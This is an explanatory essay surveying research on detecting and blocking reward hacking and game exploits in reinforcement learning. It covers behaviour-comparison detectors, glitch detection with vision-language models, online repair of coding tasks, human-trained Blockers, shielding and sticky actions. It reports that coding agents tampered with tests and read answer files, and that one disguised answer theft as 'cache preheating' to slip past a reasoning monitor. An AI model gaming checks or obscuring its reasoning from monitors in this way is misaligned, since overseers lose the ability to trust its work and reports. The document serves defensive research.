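Another reader argued that the tool is either unworkable or redundant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the agent trains on those predictions as its reward. On this argument, if RLHF can't teach a program the fuzzy line between skill and cheating, the glitch blocker fails. If it can, developers can apply RLHF directly to the agent they want to train, and the blocker only reduces the resources needed. The author conceded that the reader might be right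 and suggested treating the tool as one more imperfect technique with different strengths and weaknesses.

In practice RLHF works partly, but the dilemma assumes that it either works or doesn't. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, so it only looked like it was holding the ball. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents playing the Atari games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye earned high scores from a learned reward model but low scores in the actual game. A program reading memory could have checked the real score, or the distance between the claw and the ball, which the camera didn't show.

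A second check can add something as long as it draws on different evidence. It adds less if the blocker learns from the same human judgments as the reward model, because the two may then share blind spots. Making the process take fewer resources would also be a benefit, and this is most of what the author claims for the tool.

A third objection is that some glitch-like behaviour is valuable. The reader who raised it was thinking of a "prepotent" AI, roughly one too powerful for people to stop, acting on human values as a whole. A blocker might classify virtual worlds as a cheat, because they produce good experiences by cutting people off from reality. The reader thinks a future without them would lose a great deal. The reader's other example is people who choose, after long reflection, to alter their minds so that they care only about pleasure. The reader doesn't know whether that would be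 a mistake, so doesn't want a machine to forbid it permanently.

The author replied that the tool wasn't for such a system. The reader doubted that this excluded much, arguing that strong optimisers become prepotent by default and that projects to build weak general optimisers would be hard to tell apart from projects to build strong ones. The exchange ended when the reader realised that the author might have simulated training in mind.

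The objection is much weaker in a simulation, because a developer who blocks something by mistake can remove the block and train again. It still applies in part, because a tool can block good play that looks wrong. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like an error to many people who watched it, and a tool that blocked strange moves in Go would have made AlphaGo a worse player. The scoring rule subtracts points for blocking fair play, but at half the rate it adds them for stopping a glitch. A tool that blocked one glitch of importance 1 and one brilliant move with a benefit of 1 would still score 5.

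### Detectors that compare agents

Nobody appears to have built the whole tool, which would read any game's memory, find the important values and block glitches during play. Researchers have built parts of it, mostly for other purposes, and some of this work is older than the post.

Pan and colleagues set up a test called Polynomaly, in which a detector has to tell acceptable agents from problematic ones without seeing the true reward. The detector can compare each agent with a trusted one that people have checked and found reasonably good, which serves much the same purpose as the clean runs in the post. The tasks involve controlling self-driving cars in traffic and setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic. In one traffic task, large agents learned to raise the average speed by stopping cars on a slip road so that they never joined the motorway. Average journey times got worse because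 those cars were stuck.

The detectors measure how differently the two agents would act in the same situation. One measure, the Hellinger distance, is half the sum of (√*p* − √*q*)² over all the actions, where *p* is the probability that the trusted agent chooses an action and *q* is the probability that the other agent does. It is 0 when the agents behave identically and 1 when they never choose the same action. If the trusted agent brakes 90 per cent of the time and accelerates 10 per cent, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. A detector repeats the measurement along the route and takes either the average or the range (the largest value minus the smallest).

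The table gives the chance that each detector rates a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

| Task and fault in the reward | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
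| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road counted | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic rules, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60 per cent on at least one task, and the one that does best on the epidemic does worst on three of the four traffic problems. The figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 agents. The top row had seven problematic agents and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so each pair accounts for nearly 5 points of the score.

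These detectors also can't distinguish a cheat from an expert, because an agent's behavior will be far from the trusted agent's whether it cheats or just plays much better. And because they evaluate an agent only after whole runs, they could alert a developer to stop training but couldn't block individual moves.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran automated detectors for six kinds of reward hacking on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of the real cases, and 78.4 per cent of the cases they flagged were real. They increased computation by less than 5 per cent, which should meet the post's requirement for little lag. But a larger share of their alarms would be false with agents that rarely cheat, because there would be fewer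 real cases to flag.

### Detectors that watch the screen

A program that works from the screen image doesn't need to find values in the game's memory, so it is easier to move from one game to another. Vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions about them in words, let it do this without new code for each game.

*RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 frames from a demonstration shooting game, half with a glitch and half without. The glitches were missing objects, overlapping solid objects, floating characters, broken textures and wrong lighting. GPT-5 found only 34 per cent of the glitches when it judged single frames. When it also had a clean frame from a similar moment in the same video, it found 64 per cent, and 87 per cent of its alarms were correct. This supports the proposal's idea of learning from glitch-free play, but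 people had picked the clean frames by hand. When GPT-5 instead used the latest frame it had itself judged clean, it found 48 per cent.

GPT-5 was right in 87 per cent of its alarms, but half the frames in that test contained a glitch. That works out to about 48 false alarms on the 500 clean frames. At that rate, checking five frames a second would produce more than 500 false alarms in a 20-minute session with no glitches. Gemini 3 Flash Preview found nearly every glitch when it had a clean frame for comparison, but it also flagged roughly 350 of the 500 clean frames, up from about 130 without the comparison. It seems to have treated many ordinary differences between two frames as faults.

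Video gives a model more context, but detecting a glitch still requires knowledge of what is normal in that particular game. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a boat flying through the sky, which might be a physics failure in one game and normal in another. The researchers collected 5,238 short clips from 120 games and asked models to describe each glitch and say when it happened. In Human: Fall Flat, where the characters are floppy by design, one model labelled their bending limbs a glitch and missed a crane that was falling apart.

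To reduce such errors, Zheng and colleagues built a system called GLIDE. It first summarises the whole clip, then runs a debate about each suspicious moment. One copy of the model produces a tester's argument that the event is a glitch, another produces a designer's argument that it is intended, and a third produces the verdict. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, GLIDE raised precision from 10.4 to 34.6 per cent and recall from 14.7 to 45.1 per cent. (Precision is the share of reported glitches that are real, and recall is the share of real glitches that the system reports. Both scores here also depend on how well the descriptions match.) Without the debate, precision fell to 28.9 per cent.

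The improvement is large, but the result is still poor, especially since the test is easier than detecting glitches in ordinary play. The clips come from a Reddit forum where players post glitches, and they contain about one every 19 seconds. The models were also fairly old and small, so newer ones may do much better. But better visual recognition wouldn't be enough in every case, because Mario standing beyond a locked door looks the same whether he used a glitch or had enough stars to open it.

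### Repairing the task instead of stopping the player

The closest thing to an "autorobustifier" so far works on programming tasks. An agent writes code and earns reward if the code passes a set of tests. A glitch here is a way to pass without solving the problem, such as editing the tests or reading the answers from a file left in the folder.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, describe a system that closes such loopholes while training continues:

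1. The agent attempts a task 16 times and gets its normal reward each time, even when it has cheated.
2. A set of checks examines the attempts that passed. They look for changes to the test files, for reading of data the code shouldn't need, and for interference with the way the tests compare answers. They also rerun the code in a clean copy of the task without the extra files.
3. If a check finds something, a second language model proposes a repair, such as locking the test files or moving the answers out of reach.
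4. The system tries out the repair. The task's description and existing tests must be intact, the suspected cheat must now fail, and a known good solution must still pass.
5. A repair that meets all these conditions takes effect in later training, and the system can copy it to similar tasks.

Over 160 rounds of training, the unprotected agent cheated successfully in an average of 36.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.06 per cent for the agent trained with repairs and copying. The protected agent also learned more. Given eight tries at each of 120 new tasks, it honestly solved 46.7 per cent of them at least once, compared with 21.7 per cent for the unprotected agent.

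The system handles false alarms well. Two of the training runs produced 29,709 valid solutions that passed the tests. The checks wrongly started 448 repair jobs, none of which led to a repair. If the suspected cheat is a valid solution, it should behave like the known good one, so no repair can make one fail while the other passes. The false alarm uses some computing time, but the agent keeps its reward.

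That safeguard would only partly carry over to games. If a developer used a recorded clean run as the known good solution and the detector flagged a door on the recorded route, no repair could close the door and still let the recording finish, so the door would stay open. But if the detector flagged a clever, fair jump that the recorded player hadn't tried, a repair could forbid the jump and still meet every condition. Lu and colleagues assume that all valid solutions behave alike under the tests, which is reasonable for programs that compute the same answer but doesn't hold for fair playthroughs that take different routes.

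Lu and colleagues also tried leaving the loopholes open and punishing the agent when it seemed to be cheating. When a monitor read the agent's reasoning as well as its code, the average cheating rate was 39.6 per cent, slightly higher than with no protection. The agent began to describe its cheats as ordinary engineering, calling the theft of answers from the answer file "cache preheating", and the monitor came to catch fewer than 1 per cent of them. Punishment based on what the code did when it ran cut cheating to 0.14 per cent. However, it also took reward away from more than ten slow but honest solutions for every real cheat, and the agent could solve 38.3 per cent of the new tasks. These results support the author's reply to the redundancy objection, since checks on the program's actions prevented cheating much better than a monitor that read the agent's explanations.

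But Lu and colleagues wrote this system's checks by hand, while the general tool the post imagines would have to learn its own. The checks also missed one type of shortcut completely. In one task, the two sample tests used the inputs 3 and 7, which both have the answer 1. The agent wrote code that returned 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The checks didn't catch this because the agent had touched no forbidden file and broken no rule. To catch such cases, the researchers added a method that runs several of the agent's solutions on extra inputs and looks for disagreements. On a set of 32 tasks with few tests, this reduced cheating from 22.3 to 2.1 per cent.

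Other researchers have also found that blocking exploits requires knowledge of each task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe the usual response as manual and reactive, with people finding an exploit, discarding the result and patching that one test. After finding that 323 of 1,968 tasks were open to cheating, they set one model to attack the tests and another to repair them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found exploits in 22 per cent of 1,860 tasks. They note that extending existing defences to varied tasks means deciding, for each one, what the agent may touch and what counts as success. According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), even planting a known bug as a trap for cheats takes separate work in each environment. An agent that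 falls into the trap may not have meant to cheat, since it could have opened a file out of curiosity or triggered the bug by accident.

The timing of a repair also matters. In the programming experiments, repairs that took effect 20 rounds late worked about as well as immediate ones, because the agent hadn't yet learned to rely on cheating. Lu and colleagues also started repairs on an agent that was already cheating in 88.3 per cent of its training attempts. Its cheating on the repaired tasks fell to zero within two rounds, but it still cheated in about 86 per cent of its attempts at new tasks with the loopholes open.

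## Road Runner: slowing the game so that a person can block an exploit

A person who knows a game can often recognise an exploit, but an agent in training acts too fast for anyone to check each move. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues slowed down three Atari games so that a person could inspect every action and block the bad ones. They then trained a neural network to copy that person's decisions, and returned the games to full speed. Their wider aim was for an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe, which they define as an action the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, such as driving into a pedestrian. Atari games were an easy place to practise, and one of them, Road Runner, has a well-known exploit.

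### Dying to replay the first level

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs along a desert road while Wile E. Coyote chases it. According to *OCAtari* (2023), the bird has three lives and loses one when, for example, the Coyote catches it, a truck hits it or it falls off a cliff. It scores points by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the Coyote. The paper's rules include no point deduction for dying.

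Agents that train on this score have learned to die at a particular moment on Level 1, which makes the game repeat part of the level. They play Level 1 well but take a long time to master Level 2, so the replay earns them more points than moving on. Saunders and colleagues call this the Score Exploit and say that a human player would never get stuck in it.

The exploit stalls, like the boat that circled the lagoon, and slowing the game wouldn't discourage it. The slower clock only helps the overseer.

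Dying can also be a shortcut. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked rooms and traps, that learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. It then often reached the end of the level on its last life, when a bug in the Atari software stopped it from going further. The researchers prevented this by ending the episode at the first death.

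The same rule would probably prevent the Score Exploit, since an agent whose episode ends when it dies can't collect points from a replay. A program can apply this rule perfectly by tracking the number of lives. Saunders and colleagues were interested in dangers that nobody can define so simply, so they had a person, and later a network, recognise from the screen when the agent was about to die.

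### A person between the agent and the game

The scheme works like this:

1. The agent sees the current screen and proposes an action.
2. The overseer lets a safe action through. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward.
3. The computer stores each screen and proposed action, along with whether the overseer blocked it.
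4. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train a neural network, which they call the Blocker, to predict the overseer's decisions.
5. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker never stops watching.

Saunders and Sastry were the overseers. They didn't need to be good at the games, because they had chosen catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and the substitute action is "up". Moving there is harmless in the real game, but forbidding it makes a simple test. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and the substitute action is the same move without firing.

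In Road Runner, the agent must not die on Level 1. When the Blocker rejects an action there, the agent receives the penalty and chooses again. The Blocker always allows at least one action, the one it rates least likely to be catastrophic.

Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the mistake that causes it may come hundreds of frames earlier, and a person would have to foresee the loss at that point.

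The overseer averaged 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong. The Space Invaders agent chose an action every four frames, which is 15 times a second at a console's normal speed. A person working at the Pong rate would need Space Invaders to run 12 times slower. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum time a person needs at 0.1 seconds per observation, so even the fastest overseer couldn't keep up at normal speed.

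Blocking also changed which situations the overseer saw. The Space Invaders agent starts on the left. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond the barrier's edge, where it was safe, and went many episodes without moving under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to collect enough examples, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

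### Where to set the blocking threshold

The Blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that look more like the ones the overseer blocked. It stops any action that scores above a chosen threshold. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but also blocks a lot of fair play. Raising it allows more fair play but also more catastrophes.

During the overseen part of Pong, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic. At that rate, 16,600 observations would include 100 catastrophic actions and 16,500 harmless ones. Suppose a low threshold catches all 100 but also stops 10 per cent of the harmless actions, or 1,650. A higher threshold might stop only 1 per cent of the harmless actions, or 165, but miss two catastrophic ones. Even two misses in 100 matter if those actions earn points, because the agent will learn to repeat them.

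Saunders and colleagues therefore started with a very low threshold and raised it only until the agent could learn the game. A low threshold makes sense when a miss means an accident, but a designer who also wants to protect clever play would have to give false positives more weight. In Space Invaders, for example, the Blocker forbids shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it. The agent didn't seem to use this tactic, so its score didn't suffer, but a player who relied on it would have lost a fair technique.

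### Results in the three games

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 5,000 per million frames to 100.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by agents it hadn't trained with, including one that used a different learning algorithm and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone. A developer could therefore reuse a Blocker without more human labor, at least when the rule is this simple. The forbidden zone in Pong is a strip of the screen, and a tiny network was enough to learn it.

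Road Runner was harder because there are many ways to die. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for most of the run, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker still stopped the usual form of the Score Exploit, but the agent had found another way to die that looked different from anything in the Blocker's training examples.

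The agent didn't need to know anything about the Blocker for this to happen. It tried actions partly at random. Deaths that the Blocker detected brought penalties, but one it missed brought a replay and more points, so training made that death more common. A small gap in a Blocker can therefore do a lot of damage if the agent earns reward by exploiting it.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their labels for the 20,000 frames. After they retrained the Blocker, the average death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.002 for the early version. The improvement shows how much a Blocker depends on careful labels. The new Blocker may still have had gaps, since the early one had also looked reliable for millions of frames.

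A more general difficulty is that the Blocker learns from the agent's early play. As the agent improves, it reaches screens that the overseer never labelled. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that a person must then either watch throughout training or come back whenever something new happens, and coming back requires a reliable way to detect new situations.

### Why penalties alone never reached zero

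The simplest alternative is to punish catastrophes without preventing them. To test this, Saunders and colleagues trained agents under a human overseer, then removed the blocking but kept the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never bring a net gain. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not converge to zero in any of the games.

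In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops getting penalties, so its recent experience no longer teaches it to stay away. Eventually it goes back in, gets penalised and learns to avoid the zone again. Saunders gives the example of a self-driving car that completes so many trips without hitting anyone that it forgets that hitting people is bad.

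To check this explanation, they took an agent that had mastered Pong and counted how often it attempted a forbidden move while the Blocker was still in place. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose its actions with some randomness or always took the one it rated highest.

| Choice of action | Still learning? | Forbidden attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness | Yes | 0.012 |
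| Always the top choice | Yes | 0.079 |
| Some randomness | No | 0.003 |
| Always the top choice | No | 0 |

Random choices can't be the main cause, because removing them while the agent was still learning raised the rate. Turning off learning cut the rate with or without random choices. The learning agent's probability of choosing a forbidden action also kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 0.3. A developer could freeze an agent like this after training, but that doesn't help while it is still learning.

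The evidence for forgetting comes only from Pong. The Space Invaders agent had another handicap. Its software reduced every reward and penalty to plus or minus 1, so a penalty could never outweigh the points from a whole episode.

### How much human time it takes

The 4.5 hours of oversight may sound cheap, but it depended on the agent making plenty of mistakes early. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with a simple formula:

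*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

Here *C* is the total time, *t* is the time the person needs per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations per catastrophic observation, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, they would have needed about 111 days of non-stop watching to collect the same 120 examples. Training the Blocker takes more human time when the agent is better behaved, because the person spends nearly all the time approving harmless moves.

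Rare glitches cause the same problem. In the earlier example of one glitch in a 20-minute session, *ρ* is 72,000. Collecting 120 examples at 0.8 seconds per frame would take 80 days without a break.

| Case | Observations per catastrophe | Human time for 120 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 166 | 4.4 hours |
| One glitch per 20-minute session | 72,000 | 80 days |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the zone | 100,000 | 111 days |

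A person has to watch for longer when the dangerous places are hard to reach. Saunders and colleagues consider a Blocker for Montezuma's Revenge that would stop the agent from walking off ledges. Agents of that period might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and the researchers estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year. This would take 347 eight-hour days at a tenth of a second per frame, or two and a half years around the clock at the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds.

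They suggest several ways to cut the time. The Blocker could learn from fewer examples, for instance if the person also explained what made an action catastrophic. The agent could seek out catastrophes early, so that the person sees more of them. If somebody performed a known glitch once every 1,000 frames, the 80 days would fall to about 27 hours, though it might be better for a developer who knows a glitch that well to patch it. The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar parts of the game. This saves the most time in a large game, but the program that calls the person back must never miss a new kind of danger.

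### Two limits on slowing the game

Saunders and colleagues say that slowing may not be possible, because some real-world tasks are fast by nature. Motorway traffic can't be slowed to one-twelfth speed, and Saunders notes that even a safety driver in a self-driving car may not react in time. *MILE* (2025), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, points out that a person usually can't see a robot's next action in advance, because showing an action without performing it is difficult and slow. The overseer therefore has to predict the action, whereas the Atari scheme could hold it back for inspection.

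The other limit is that slowing a task on a computer, where a designer can control the speed, may make training take too long. If the 12 to 24 hours of full-speed training ran at one-twelfth speed, it would last 6 to 12 days. Slowing to a speed a person can follow adds even more time when training normally runs faster than real time, as Dharna and colleagues say it often does for games. Saunders and colleagues avoided most of this delay by slowing only the first 4.5 hours, which worked because all their catastrophes could happen at the start of a game. They estimate that the labour would have increased by orders of magnitude if the overseer had needed to wait for the agent to reach Level 2 of Road Runner.

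In a simulation, a person often doesn't need to stop an action in time. Saunders points out that a developer can let the catastrophe happen and intervene afterwards, although blocking it may still make learning more efficient if the catastrophe would end the episode early or leave the simulation running in a broken state. To stop an agent from benefiting from an exploit, someone could watch recordings at any speed and remove the reward before the agent trains on them. Slowing software down is more useful when it affects real people but can wait, as with a chatbot whose replies a person checks before they are sent.

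### Shields built from written rules

Shielding works out what to stop from a written rule, rather than learning it from examples as a Blocker does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a specification and a simplified model of how the environment responds to actions. They write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or next be true.

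One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Treating this as a game against the worst possible luck, the shield-building program finds every situation in which a violation could be forced, then forbids any action that might lead to one. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill it. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres. In between, the agent is free to learn how to save energy.

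A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it, as the Blocker did in Pong. Alshiekh and colleagues tried a shield on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it was not allowed to surface while it had plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. With the shield, the agent never broke either rule and learned as well as it did without one.

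This gives a stronger guarantee than a learned Blocker, and nobody has to label thousands of frames. But someone must be able to write the specification, and Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model as the main downside. For the locked door in Super Mario 64, the specification is easy: Mario must never be past the door with fewer than 30 stars. The model is harder, because one that describes the game as its designers intended would treat the door as solid and putting down a rabbit beside it as harmless.

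The mathematics has the same gap. If the environment does something the model rules out, the method counts the situation as a win for the agent, and its guarantees no longer hold. Many glitches are events of this kind, so a shield can miss them even when its specification is correct.

One way round this is to use the game itself as the model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) run the emulator a few steps ahead before each action and rule out actions that have no safe continuation. The emulator reproduces the game's bugs, so the look-ahead would catch a glitch if a rule marked its result as bad.

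The researchers wrote those rules by hand, 43 of them for about 30 games, and describe the choice as "highly subjective". The simplest rules used the life counter or the score, while others looked for certain colours in certain parts of the screen. The researchers had wanted to read the console's memory directly, but found it difficult to interpret correctly even for simple rules. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, so a tool that could interpret any game's memory by itself would probably be hard to build.

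All the trained agents the researchers tested broke 24 of the 43 rules, and only four rules held for every agent. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the violations they considered simple, such as letting a gun overheat in the game Assault. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 5,832 sequences of three steps and nearly 1.9 million of five. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's own choice first. It couldn't prevent a missed throw in Bowling, because the player determines the result hundreds of frames before the ball reaches the pins.

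*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game and gives up the strict guarantee. Such a model would presumably also miss a glitch that hadn't yet appeared in its training data.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame shielding's limited use on a lack of convenient software and the difficulty of writing models. Their library, TempestPy, lets a programmer add a shield to a standard training program with a few lines of code. The programmer also chooses how much risk to allow. One setting blocks any action that carries more than a 5 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

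For a family of simple grid games, the software generates the model automatically. In one, an agent must cross slippery tiles next to lava. Agents with a shield fell in only a few times, while those without one kept falling in throughout training, even after learning to earn a reasonable reward. For other games, the programmer still has to write the model in a specialised language that many RL researchers don't know. The method also works only when the number of possible situations is small, which excludes most commercial games.

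*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that builds its model from the agent's experience and updates it during training, so nobody has to write the model by hand. But the agent sometimes has to try actions outside the shield's limits to collect data for the model, because the more the shield protects the agent, the less data there is about those actions.

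Most recent work on human intervention concerns robots, and tries to prevent damage and wasted time rather than exploits. It also slows the machine less than the Atari experiments did. In *PAKT* (2026), a person holds down a button to pause the robot's own control, guides it by hand or with a controller, and then lets it continue. The corrections become training data. The robot stops only when someone sees a problem, whereas the Atari games ran slowly the whole time a person was overseeing them.

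*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that calls a person only when a situation is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, and sets its thresholds to keep interventions within a set limit. Another method, TORL-VLA, stops a robot from getting credit for a success that came after a person rescued it, because training could otherwise reward the bad decisions that made the rescue necessary.

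Learned overseers still miss subtle failures. *UniIntervene* (2026) compares its own system with a failure detector that did poorly on two robot tasks. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.33 when the robot had to insert a memory module and 0.25 when it had to fold a towel. In the successor system, described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), a program that learns alongside the robot takes over the person's job of deciding when to step in, what to do, and when to hand control back. A person still stands by in case the program fails.

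Researchers still write rules by hand to block exploits in games. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously unknown bug in Montezuma's Revenge that let an agent collect the same reward indefinitely. The researchers wrote a check that compares the screen with the room where the bug occurs and looks for the relevant movement in the last four frames. If the agent receives a reward while both match, the program ends the run. The check doesn't require a human overseer or a slower game, but it blocks only one exploit in one game.

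## Atari: random action repeats against memorised runs

The check for the Montezuma's Revenge bug works only because somebody had already found that bug. Atari researchers also use a measure that needs no overseer and no list of forbidden tricks. They make the controls slightly unreliable so that an agent can't score well just by repeating a memorised run.

### Winning without looking at the screen

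A game is deterministic if the same inputs from the same starting point always lead to the same result. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers, and the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that lets agents play its games, originally started each game in an identical state. A list of joystick moves that scored 10,000 points once would therefore score 10,000 every time. Tool-assisted speedruns also depend on determinism, since they play back a fixed script.

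*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) argues that determinism weakens the ALE as a test. An agent can reach a high score while ignoring the screen but may fail after a tiny disturbance, and few tasks outside the ALE are as deterministic.

Irpan (2018) describes a learning system for Ms. Pac-Man that saved its moves whenever it completed a level and replayed them whenever that level came up again, so it had to solve each level only once. It scored 1 million points, against a human high score of 266,330. Without the replays, it scored about 25,000.

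Some of Machado's co-authors had written a program, the Brute, to exploit determinism deliberately. It works like this:

1. The Brute identifies each situation by the full history of actions and screens that led to it.
2. It stores these histories as a tree, with a branch for each action it has tried.
3. One trial of each branch is enough, because the same choice always has the same result. The program works back from the ends of the branches to calculate the best score available from each point.
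4. It follows the best run found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one.

The Brute cannot use what it has learned when it reaches a familiar screen by a new route. Yet in 2015 it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. In a comparison by Machado and colleagues over 50 million frames (nearly ten days of continuous play), it beat both learning algorithms in two of five games.

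### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. On each frame, the ALE repeats the previous frame's action with a set probability (0.25 is standard) and otherwise carries out the one the agent has just chosen. Unlike with throttling, the game still runs at full speed and the agent can change its choice at any time.

Suppose a glitch needs 20 inputs on 20 consecutive frames, each different from the last. Each input has a 75 per cent chance of arriving on time, so the sequence works with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. Frames on which the player holds the same direction carry no risk, because the repeated action is the one the player intended. If the 20 frames included only four changes of input, the sequence would work 32 per cent of the time.

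This may be enough to remove the incentive to cheat. In the earlier worked example, the glitched finish had a return of 0.366 and the honest one 0.0066. If a failed attempt ends the episode with nothing, a glitch that works 0.3 per cent of the time has an expected return of about 0.0012, so the honest route is better. Glitches that need fewer than about 14 inputs are still better than the honest route.

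An agent that can retry after a failure is harder to deter. If each attempt takes 20 steps and carries no other penalty, the 20-input glitch is worth about 0.0063, almost as much as the intended route.

Sticky actions hurt ordinary play less, because most moves don't have to land on one exact frame. They delay a new input by a third of a frame on average. (The delay is *k* frames with probability 0.25^*k* × 0.75; the paper's formula swaps the two probabilities.) The table shows how much a little leeway in timing helps, if the agent presses at the first useful moment and holds the input until it takes effect.

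| Frames in which each input works | Chance that one input is in time | Chance that 20 inputs are all in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 28% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 92% |

Many Atari agents choose an action only every four frames, while the ALE applies the chance of a repeat on every frame. The chance that a new action has no effect on any of the four frames is therefore only 1 in 256.

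### Scores with and without the measure

Machado and colleagues tested the Brute and two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ), in five games. DQN trains a neural network on the screen image. Sarsa(λ) is an older method, which here used hand-designed image features. Each cell gives the average score without sticky actions, then with them.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
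| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62 per cent of its score in every game, while DQN lost at most 11 per cent. Machado and colleagues conclude that random action repeats had a substantial effect only on the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on Sarsa(λ), which lost almost a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders.

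Each program trained and played under the same setting, so with sticky actions the Brute had to search for a good run in a game where the same actions could give different results. The table therefore doesn't show how well a run found in the deterministic game would score if sticky actions were added afterwards.

Later tests also found that sticky actions can lower learning agents' scores. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for RL research, reports that they usually did so for both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor, but left Rainbow ahead. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) retested Rainbow with sticky actions, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human world record 100. Its median score fell from 4.2 to 2.6. Sticky actions may account for only part of the fall, because the retest also let training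 episodes continue after the agent lost a life and gave it all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones.

### Weaker kinds of randomness

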